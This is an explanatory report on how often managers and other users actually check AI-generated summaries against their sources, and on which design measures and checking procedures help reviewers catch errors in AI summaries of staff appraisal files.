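Consultants suspect that many managers skip the check. In Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?*, Ilene Gochman, who works on assessment and succession at the firm, is "sure some leaders use the material AI prepares 'as is'". The article suggests that managers have too much to do since companies cut layers of middle management. That is plausible, but it is an impression from people who sell advice on the subject, and it doesn't show how many managers do this.

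### How often people follow a link

Studies of search engines and chatbots have counted how often users check sources, but employers have not counted how often managers do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT answered each question in up to three sentences, and the site added zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

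Answers without citations scored 7.73 for trust on average, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation was enough to gain whatever trust citations could add. In the study's regression, relevant citations added 0.39 of a point and random ones only about 0.13, so the abstract's finding that even random citations raised trust is weaker than it sounds.

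The relevance of the citations may not have caused even this difference. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one. Those who didn't saw the same thing in both groups, so part of the gap between relevant and random citations may come from chance differences between the people in each group. More important for appraisal, participants left the citations unchecked on more than 90% of the answers that had any, so their trust in those answers could not have depended on where the links led.

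The researchers counted a check whenever the mouse passed over a citation, which happened on 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. This definition is generous because it includes people who only glanced at an address, and perhaps some who moved the mouse there by accident. Of the 197 participants, 83 (42%) checked at least once. An employer that asks its managers whether they ever open the sources could get a similarly reassuring number even if the managers leave nine out of ten summaries unchecked.

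People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt makes people check, although what someone finds can create doubt too. If doubt does come first, source links will do little to help people catch errors in a summary that sounds right. More surprisingly, participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a manager who finds a link to the wrong comment will look harder at the rest of the summary.

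The setting was very different from staff appraisal. Participants received two dollars, asked whatever they liked, and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. Many probably knew the answer already.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the advantage of recording ordinary behaviour. It used browsing data from 900 American adults, who made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was not. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

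The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew ran the searches again in April to see which ones produced a summary and counted only the first three links in each. The comparison with ordinary results also doesn't prove that the summaries caused people to click less, since Google tends to show them for longer searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Most importantly, someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has no duty to verify the answer, so the Pew figure can't be used to estimate how often managers check summaries. But it does show that people can leave a visible link almost entirely unused.

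People's accounts of their own search habits are more favourable than the browsing data. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, about a third of the participants commented on Google's summaries. Most of those who read them were sceptical, and nobody reported ending a search at the summary. In the Pew data, a quarter of visits to a page with a summary ended the browsing session. The two groups were different, and people may take more care with health searches, so the contrast doesn't prove that the interviewees were wrong about their own habits.

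Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in a British Ipsos survey say they click through to links. The survey was part of a study for online publishers, who lose income when readers don't click. It counted people, whereas Pew counted visits, so both figures could be right even if people behaved the same way on the two services. Counting the summaries that reviewers checked, preferably from software logs, would be a better measure of what they do, since a manager who checks one in 50 can truthfully say that they click on links.

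### What people choose to check

Counting clicks doesn't explain why someone checks one statement and accepts the next. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, use chatbots for their own work. Each thought aloud during half an hour on a task they had already planned, then answered questions. The team at City St George's, University of London did not tell participants beforehand that it was interested in checking.

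Four of the participants used a chatbot to summarise papers. When they knew the paper, they sometimes noticed something in the summary that seemed wrong and went back to the source. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although readers most need the original when they don't know the paper. The finding comes from very few people, but the same thing could easily happen in a calibration meeting, where most people know the employee only from the summary.

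Six of the 16 put off checking until they needed to use the information, for instance in a thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. In appraisal, it should arise when the manager writes the rating. But a manager who pasted a sentence from the summary into a draft weeks earlier may by then see it as something they already know.

Some participants saw an error and let it stand. One noticed that a summary named the model GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can also read images, and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". The same person did check what the summary said about the data, which was the purpose of the task. Saving effort this way is sensible as long as the reader can tell which details matter. In a staff file, the difference between "one deadline" and "deadlines" may look just as trivial to a manager in a hurry.

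A successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. Another participant looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant was satisfied that the model hadn't made it up and skipped the next two quotations. Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful, so general distrust evidently does not lead people to check each statement.

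Thinking aloud reveals only the decisions people are aware of, and the paper acknowledges that the observer could not see most quick decisions not to check. The participants may therefore have accepted far more without checking than the examples suggest. They also had a professional interest in accuracy that many managers would not share after writing several other reviews that week.

*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026), a study at the Technion in Israel, found more checking, but its participants were observed more closely. Thirty adults used both Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat to look into questions such as whether a detox diet was safe. All of them consulted at least three sources when using Google, while half clicked on Bing-Chat's sources to check its answer. Twelve treated the machine as more objective than people, and one participant said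 they had never thought to open the sources.

Half is much higher than Pew's 1%, but it again counts people who clicked at some point, not the answers they checked. The participants were sharing their screens with an interviewer who was paying them and would later question them about credibility, which, according to the paper, probably increased their effort. The sessions also took place in summer 2023, when most of the participants had hardly used such tools.

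Those who did click usually asked whether Bing-Chat had summarised its sources correctly. They didn't look for independent sources that might disagree. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the chatbot may have chosen bad sources. In appraisal, whether the summary matches its sources is the right question to start with, because the comments in the file are the evidence it is supposed to reflect. But a similar weakness remains, because the links lead only to comments the summary used, not to those it left out.

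### Looking at the source and still missing the error

Reviewers can open the source and still not check it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

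| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists judged images for a living and had the image in front of them every time, without having to click through to it. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave the correct rating less than half the time. The same mechanism may lead a manager who has already read "often misses deadlines" to see the comment about the deadline as confirmation and skim over the part about the supplier.

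The percentages do not carry over to staff appraisal. A mammogram is more ambiguous than a comment such as "one deadline slipped", and a reader can settle many disputes about a staff comment by rereading it. The researchers also arranged the errors to mislead. However, good summary software would also produce a run of correct results at the start. If 1% of claims are wrong and each summary has 12, a manager who checks every claim will on average get through about eight summaries before finding an error. Many would decide well before then that checking was a waste of time.

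*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies from doctors to patients. In trials in working clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. It is encouraging that people don't simply send a text they must answer for under their own name. But many of the studies measured how much doctors changed the wording, and a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without opening the patient's record. The Yale instructors also edited their notes, but left both fabrications in.

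### Whether managers would do better

A manager has two advantages over the people in most of these studies, and the first is knowing the employee. A manager who remembers the supplier's failure will probably question "often misses deadlines", just as the Yale instructors caught most distortions of what they had said. This protects the employee only if the manager saw the event or heard about it. Peer feedback is valuable largely because colleagues see things that the manager does not, and the manager knows little more about those things than an outsider does.

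The second advantage is responsibility, since a manager signs the review and may have to defend it to the employee. Nobody has to do that after a Google search. The three physicians who verified every draft felt that their responsibility for the patient required it. But a doctor's mistake can injure someone and lead to a lawsuit, while a manager who wrongly lowers a rating will often hear nothing more about it. A manager's responsibility therefore probably leads them to check claims that could cause an argument, such as an accusation of misconduct, more than the mild criticisms that keep someone from being promoted.

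The number of files and the deadline make checking less likely. A manager with 13 reviews of 12 claims each has 156 claims to check. At Slobodkin and colleagues' 22 seconds per claim, this would take just under an hour, which is manageable. A member of a calibration meeting that covers 40 employees would need nearly three hours, and may reasonably assume that each manager has already done the checking. If the managers expect the meeting to catch their mistakes, the claims may go unchecked.

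Reviewers' tendency to accept summaries that match their existing opinions is a more serious problem, because extra time would not remove it. The London researchers tended to accept information that fitted what they knew. In the Technion study, 16 of the 30 participants looked for or favoured information that supported their original view, on both Google and Bing-Chat. One of them, who disliked disposable utensils from the start, asked the chatbot for the disadvantages of bamboo ones. A manager who already considers an employee unreliable has no reason to doubt a summary that says so, and if they search the file, they may well use terms likely to confirm that view, such as "late".

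Selective checking of this kind can make an appraisal less fair than no checking at all. Suppose the software makes as many mistakes in an employee's favour as against her. A manager who thinks poorly of her will look up the surprising praise and delete whatever is exaggerated, but will leave the exaggerated criticism because it sounds right. The remaining errors then all count against her. For an employee the manager likes, the remaining errors are all favourable. In both cases, the manager can truthfully say that they checked the summary against the records.

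## What makes reviewers check more, or check better

An employer might get better checking by having managers write down their view of an employee before they open the AI summary, so that the view can't come from the summary. The employer could also make each check quicker, have the software mark doubtful claims, or give reviewers a stronger reason to care about mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on managers reading AI summaries of staff files, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

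### Judging before reading the summary

Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe software from Australia's national science agency that evaluates documents such as research papers and grant proposals. A human reviewer has to finish an independent evaluation before the software reveals its own. The software then shows the two side by side, highlights where they differ and gives the evidence for each AI judgment. In an appraisal, the manager would read the comments and propose a rating before seeing the AI summary. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software by simulating the review of one research paper, but did not test whether it helps people catch errors.

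*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same step for accountants, who would record their conclusion, evidence and confidence before seeing any AI text. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people stick to a wrong first estimate. The second outcome is a real danger in appraisal, because a manager with a poor opinion of an employee would have written it down before seeing a summary that might contradict it.

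Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. Its best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates today's chatbots. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

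When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The figure was 27% for people who had to answer first, wait or click before seeing it, and 49% for people with no AI. Those who answered first did not do significantly better than those who waited or clicked. If their first answers were about as accurate as those of people without AI, many of them must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

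Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% correct against 56%), apparently because people also rejected some good advice. People also found these designs more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. Their success on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

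Later results are less encouraging. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation. The paper suggests that an argument aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, which could also be a problem for DOCUEVAL's side-by-side comparison. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

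In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues gave participants source documents to check, as a manager would have. Thirty-four IBM employees each answered eight questions about company policy, such as those on parental leave and hotel bookings. For each question, they had an AI-drafted answer and the relevant policy document, which averaged 555 words. Half of the drafts contained fabrications. In half of their tasks, some employees had to write their own answer before seeing the draft. Others had to read the document first, or saw highlights on the sentences most similar to the draft.

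None of these measures significantly offset the harm from fabrications in the drafts. The employees' final answers averaged 4.34 out of 6 for quality when the draft contained a fabrication and 5.77 when it did not. The fabrications may not explain the whole gap, because they always appeared in drafts for the same four questions, which may have been harder. With only about 11 people per measure, the study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

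Some employees wrote their own answer and then abandoned it. One wrote that they did not have the information but, after seeing the AI's fabricated draft, told the customer to sign up for benefits with a new employer. Others kept the AI's false statement that staff could use the corporate card for a private hotel stay and added the correct rule from their own answer, that staff must use a personal card. A manager could similarly write "reliable" and then paste in "often misses deadlines". Writing first also took more work, and one participant said editing was always easier than starting from scratch.

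An employer could instead question reviewers after they have read the AI's text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including a news summary and an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Depending on the condition, participants were asked to identify the plan's assumptions, consider what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither.

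Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the abstract says that this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". However, the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if prompt, not with no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions prompt seemed to make people less accurate. That analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so its coding may be mixed up.

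Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people are more promising. Seven had not looked at the source material before the AI produced its draft, and the prompts often led participants back to it. This suggests asking appraisal reviewers a question they can answer only from the records, such as "How many colleagues mention a missed deadline?"

If a file is small, the reviewer can read the comments before the summary and then compare the two. Eight short comments take less than three minutes to read. Doing this for a calibration meeting that covers 40 people would take about two hours.

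### Making a check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, and accept the AI's answer when checking costs more than it is worth. For a reviewer, a simple version of the comparison is to check a claim if

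*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the check reveals an error, *L* is what the error would cost the reviewer, and *c* is the cost of the check. If 1% of claims are wrong and a check takes 22 seconds, as in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer spends about 37 minutes for each error found. At 4%, it takes about nine minutes. An employee who might lose a promotion would gladly spend 37 minutes to prevent it, but the manager does the checking and may lose nothing if the error stays. As the software improves, *p* falls, and the manager has even less reason to check.

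The team tested the argument on mazes, in five experiments with 731 online participants. A simulated AI suggested which exit to take and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve by hand, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the path. People who instead got written directions ("left, up, right"), which were harder to follow, accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the path. In another version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people tried this version.

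In an appraisal, a count could make an error similarly easy to see. If the software shows "one of eight colleagues, one event" next to "Colleagues report that she often misses deadlines", the reviewer can see the mismatch at once. An AI-written paragraph justifying the claim is more like the written directions. But the simulated AI could mark its mistakes only because the researchers had put them there, and a summary tool usually can't mark its own. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a comment justifies the word "unreliable", whereas it is clear whether a path crosses a wall.

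Making checks faster doesn't always make them better. In a test by Xu, Liu and colleagues, an improved layout made people faster but no better at finding claims that lacked evidence.

Another way to save effort is to show detail in stages, so that reviewers look closely only where something seems wrong. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a system for food scientists. It answers questions from a database of facts extracted from research papers. It first shows a short summary of the evidence, and users must tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed it before they see the answer. They can open groups of related facts, then single facts, then the sentence in the paper that a fact came from.

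The team designed VArify after watching five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for support, and one was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information". Six food scientists then tried the system. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that researchers had injected it into the berries. The missed deadline is similar, because the words are in the record but the context changes their meaning.

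The test had no comparison group and did not measure time, and Lee and colleagues say it does not show that overreliance fell. Two of the six scientists sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one of them found the delayed answer confusing. People can also tick a box without reading anything. An AI also writes the opening summary, which may contain errors, so for appraisal it would be safer to start with the comments and a count. The scientists also relied on their own knowledge to notice what looked wrong. If the software fails to retrieve a fact and the user doesn't know it, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

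### Signals of doubt

Software can also direct attention with phrases that express uncertainty. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), six people in Seoul answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and half of the sources were plainly unrelated to the answer. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with such a phrase and 30% of the others.

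This is a large difference, but it comes from only six people, who could look things up only through a "View Source" button. The results on whether they accepted the answers are weaker still. The expression of doubt cut acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated, and from 63.3% to 56.7% when it was relevant. Sohn and colleagues conclude that doubt matters more when the source is unrelated, but with 60 answers in each group, the two reductions differ by only two answers.

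Taken together, the paper's figures also look strange. They imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they couldn't have known which sources were relevant.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports a larger experiment, with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions may therefore be a useful warning, but a summary can easily leave them out. If one colleague calls an employee punctual and another complains about a late report, the summary should show the disagreement.

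Flags may lead reviewers to treat everything without a flag as safe. None of these experiments tested this, but the error rates of the automatic checker in the Airbnb study can be used to estimate how many untruthful summaries reviewers could miss. At those rates, the checker would flag 88 of 1,000 summaries, including 36 of the 50 untruthful ones. The table assumes that a reviewer who checks an untruthful summary always finds the problem.

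| What the reviewer checks | Summaries checked | Untruthful ones found |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of all summaries, without flags | 300 | 15 |
| 70% of the flagged ones, nothing else | 62 | 25 |
| All the flagged ones, nothing else | 88 | 36 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 |

Flags help reviewers who would otherwise check few summaries find more errors, even if they check only the flagged claims. But reviewers who would have checked everything find fewer errors if the flags narrow their attention. Reviewers may also learn to dismiss flags, because 52 of the 88 are false alarms. The 14 missed errors are unlikely to be a random sample, since a checker that often fails to detect exaggeration will leave exaggerated claims unflagged across many files. An employer that uses flags should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged claims.

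### Accountability, training and time

In one of the maze experiments, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. An employer could try something similar by holding managers responsible for errors in the summaries they approve. But the researchers knew the right exit and could pay accordingly, while an employer seldom learns that an appraisal contained an error unless the employee complains. Managers might then focus their checking on the employees most likely to complain.

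Experience in personnel work does not seem to be enough. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews suggested that they need guidance on when to override the AI.

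The result also matters for checking a summary against comments, although that is a different task from choosing between candidates with an AI's recommendation. Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, because the recommendation may look reasonable for that candidate. The differences between men and women in Gemma's summaries of care records were also hard to see in a single summary. A manager who takes full responsibility for each employee's summary would still miss such a pattern.

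It is harder to say whether training helps, because none of these experiments isolates its effect. Everyone in the maze experiments practised with the AI, saw it make mistakes and got feedback. The IBM employees were all told to verify the drafts against the document. Many still accepted wrong exits or used fabricated text, but they might have done worse without the preparation. Training should at least include some wrong summaries. The radiologists who rated mammograms saw ten correct suggestions first, and managers who see only good summaries in a product demonstration could likewise learn to trust the tool too much.

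Time pressure probably makes every measure less effective. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 estimates that pathology experts made, with AI advice, of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own independent estimate a weight of 0.55. They moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own, and seemed to move further under time stress. An employer that asks reviewers to make their own judgment first, but doesn't allow time for it, may get a hasty judgment followed by a hasty acceptance of the summary.

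### Can human oversight be relied on?

Laws and employers' policies often allow a risky tool on condition that a person oversees it. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the overseeing these policies expect, and that the requirement does harm by making flawed tools look safe enough to adopt and shifting the blame for their errors to whoever signed the decision. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee a tool before adopting it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) raises a similar doubt about clinicians, noting that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always.

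Some of the results above support the view that human review works when people can check the errors and have time to do so. At IBM, employees had a short document to check against, and they used the AI's text in 13% of the tasks with fabricated drafts, compared with 92% of the others. The drafts came from a model that is weak by today's standards, but the researchers had picked fabrications that sounded relevant to the question. In the version of the maze experiment that marked the AI's mistakes in blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

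Other results support Green. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people did worse with its help than without it, even when forced to think first. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

The two positions largely apply to different errors. A reviewer with a few minutes can find an invented project or a false "often" in a file of eight comments, so it is reasonable to rely on human review for these errors. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell that a tool describes men's achievements more fully than women's, however much time they have. Someone has to compare summaries across many employees to find that, and an employer that cites the manager's signature instead is doing what Green warned about.

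Even for errors that reviewers can find, human review depends on the employer giving them time to check. The three physicians who verified every AI-drafted report took as long as they had without the AI. If an employer buys a summary tool to save its managers' time and cuts the hours for appraisals accordingly, it may leave them too little time to check the summaries.

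## A checking procedure, with its costs and error rates

A manager with 10 files, each with a 12-claim summary, has 120 claims to check. At 45 seconds a claim, that takes 90 minutes. The procedure below is one way to use that time. Its steps follow from the studies described so far, but nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on managers.

1. Skim the source records and write down a provisional view of the employee. If there are fewer than about 30 comments, read them all.
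2. Read the summary.
3. Mark every claim that could affect the outcome, whether it helps or harms the employee.
4. Open the full passage behind each marked claim, not just the highlighted words.
5. Check numbers, and words that imply a number, such as "often" or "colleagues", by counting the events and the people in the records.
6. Look through the passages that no claim uses for anything that would change the picture.
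7. Correct the text, and delete whatever has no support.
8. Record the claims checked, the changes made and any source that stayed closed.

The evidence for judging the comments before reading the AI summary is mixed, since people often abandon their own answer for the AI's. Writing the note is still worth the minute it takes, because the manager can later see if the comments gave a different impression from the summary. Marking the favourable claims too guards against managers' habit of doubting only what surprises them.

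### The missed deadline, step by step

Suppose that eight colleagues commented on the employee in the deadline example. The manager reads all eight comments and notes "Reliable, one late delivery". The summary reads, "Colleagues report that she often misses deadlines." That claim could lower her rating, so the manager marks it and opens the full comment behind it, which mentions the supplier. None of the other seven comments describes late work. Because only one colleague reported a single late delivery, the manager must remove both "colleagues" and "often". The manager also adds one of the comments the summary left out, which thanks her for finishing a report early.

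The corrected text might read, "One of eight colleagues mentioned a deadline missed after a supplier failed. Another thanked her for finishing a report early." The manager then records the check: "I read all eight comments. One person described one missed deadline. I removed 'often' and added the supplier and the early report."

Even "one of eight" can mislead. If only two of the eight colleagues depended on her deliveries, the other six had no reason to mention deadlines, so their silence does not show that she was punctual. When the records show this, "one of the two colleagues who relied on her deliveries" would be more accurate.

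The manager may also remember other missed deadlines that no colleague wrote down. The manager can include these in the review as their own observations, with dates, so that the employee can respond to them. They do not justify leaving the sentence as it was, because it attributes the criticism to colleagues.

If the manager may not open a source, someone with access should check the claim. Otherwise the manager should take it out.

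### How many errors to expect

The Yale trial offers the closest available error rates, since Talwalkar's team found ten errors in 117 claims before the instructors edited the notes and three afterwards. If each claim has a chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per claim | Basis | Chance of at least one error in 12 claims |
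|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Talwalkar, before editing | 66% |
| 2.6% | Talwalkar, after editing | 27% |
| 1% | Assumption | 11% |

The first row's estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten errors in 117 claims. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, so the chance that a 12-claim summary contains at least one error could be anywhere from 44% to 86%.

Errors may also cluster in some summaries, for instance because one file is long or confusing. Fewer summaries would then contain errors, but each of those would contain several. At the unedited Yale rate, a 12-claim summary has one error on average. If all the errors fell in a quarter of the summaries, each of those would have about four, and a manager who found one could expect to find more.

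Error rates also vary widely between tasks. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six physicians each worked from the draft containing the fabrication, and all but the least experienced removed it. An employer therefore needs to measure the error rate on its own files and treat the Yale figures only as a starting point.

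### When to check every claim

A reviewer who checks four of 12 claims at random has a one in three chance of finding an error if there is only one. If there are two, the chance of finding at least one is 58%, and the chance of finding both is 9%. Checking the most important claims instead makes the reviewer more likely to find a harmful error, provided the reviewer can tell which those are.

Sampling is much better for judging the software than for protecting the people in the files. If 100 employees each have a 12-claim summary and errors occur at the unedited Yale rate, the summaries contain about 103 errors. Checking four claims in each summary takes HR five hours and finds about 34 errors. That is enough for a decent estimate of the error rate, but nearly 70 errors stay in the files. Checking every claim would take 15 hours.

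For decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, the reviewer should therefore check every claim. Marking then only determines which claims to check first and most carefully.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, takes a similar view of whole decisions. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making, last updated in March 2026, ad hoc spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement, because some people's decisions would get no check at all. The ICO lists promotion among the factors that can make a decision significant. The draft does not settle whether a manager may skip some claims in a file, but the ICO expects the reviewer to take the relevant data into account every time. The ICO also tells employers to record how the human was involved, and the last step of the procedure would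 provide that record.

Checking a sample of the claims is enough when little depends on the summary, for example when a manager uses it to prepare for an informal conversation about training and the employee can see it and object. The manager could check the marked claims and three or four others at random, then check the rest if any fail. If anyone later wants to use the summary in a promotion case, the unchecked claims need checking first.

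Some decisions justify a second reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, such as disciplinary cases. If each reviewer finds half of the errors, independently of the other, two reviewers will find three quarters. In practice they will probably find fewer, because an error that sounds right to one manager is likely to sound right to another.

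### What the checking costs

The 45 seconds per claim is an assumption. It is about twice what Slobodkin and colleagues measured with short quotations and close to the 47 seconds they measured with whole articles. *HoT* (2025) reports a similar time for a different task. Sixty-three students judged AI answers to maths and reading questions, and highlighting the supporting facts cut their average time from 62 seconds to 47.

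Without a good link, checking takes much longer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged a claim against ten paragraphs from Wikipedia needed two and a half minutes. At that speed, a file with 12 claims takes half an hour and ten such files take five hours. People who read a ChatGPT explanation instead needed one minute, but a manager who does the same is checking one model's text against another's.

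Claims about frequency also take longer to check, because the reviewer has to search the whole file and not just one passage. If three of the 12 claims contain words like "often" and each takes three minutes, the total rises from nine minutes to almost 16. Corrections take additional time. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, covers simulation studies in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

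The alternative is to read the records without a summary. Fuller, Morbitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the use of ChatGPT to analyze student course evaluation comments*, timed this at a pharmacy school in North Carolina. Four instructors each analysed the comments on one of their own courses, listing, for example, its five main strengths. They took 27.5 minutes on average, or about 14 seconds for each of the 470 comments across the four courses. All four read the comments at least twice.

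None of the four instructors took the average time of 27.5 minutes. Their times ranged from 20 to 50 minutes, so three must have taken 20 minutes and one 50.

Two researchers also ran the comments through ChatGPT, which took them 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per course, including the time to format and anonymise the text. Chamberland and colleagues, who cite this study in support of the Texas A&M system, write that ChatGPT did the task in seconds. Checking 12 claims adds nine minutes, so the AI route takes about 20 to 22 minutes. This is less than the instructors' average but more than the three faster instructors took. If a system prepared the comments automatically, reading and checking its summary would take about ten minutes, saving more than 17 minutes per course against the average.

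That saving would not cover a search for omissions, but the study's results are a reason to do one. The instructors and the two ChatGPT accounts agreed least, at 53%, about a course's weaknesses, which a committee would probably care about most.

Peer feedback files are usually smaller, so using a summary may save no time. The next table compares reading and checking a summary with reading the whole file once. It assumes comments of 80 words, a reading speed of 240 words a minute, one minute to read the summary and nine to check its 12 claims. It also assumes that 15 of every 40 comments go unused and that skimming is twice as fast as reading.

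| What the reviewer does | File size above which the summary saves time |
|---|---|
| Reads the summary and checks all 12 claims | 30 comments |
| Also reads the unused comments | 48 comments |
| Also skims the whole file first | 240 comments |

On these assumptions, nearly every employee's file takes less time to read than to put through the full procedure. This comparison slightly favors reading the file, because someone who reads 40 comments once may not remember them well enough to write a review. If the reviewer would otherwise read everything twice, as Fuller's instructors did, the full procedure starts to save time at about 27 comments instead of 240. For smaller files, a summary may still be useful as an index or a second opinion, but an employer should not expect it to save time.

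A shorter summary takes less time to check and generally contains fewer claims that could be wrong. At Yale, instructors' notes had a median length of 46 words when written unaided and 313 when written with AI. Asking the software for six claims would halve the checking time and, if the error rate stayed the same, the number of errors. The summary would also leave more out, so the reviewer would need to use some of the saved time to check the unused comments.

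Checking 40 summaries takes six hours, which no member of a calibration meeting will do alone, but the members can divide the work. If eight managers each check the summaries for five employees from other teams, they need 45 minutes each, and every summary gets a check from someone who did not write the review.

### Signs that reviewers are checking

An employer that adopts such a procedure will want to know whether managers follow it. Software can collect some evidence of this without giving managers extra work, but bad figures on any measure can have an innocent explanation, and managers can easily produce good figures without checking properly.

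*Opening logs* record which sources a manager opened. The most useful figure is the share of claims whose source the manager opened before approving the summary. Managers will be more tempted to click without reading once the employer starts counting. A manager who read all eight comments at the start would also look negligent in the log, because they had no need to click on any links. The software should therefore count comments opened anywhere in the system.

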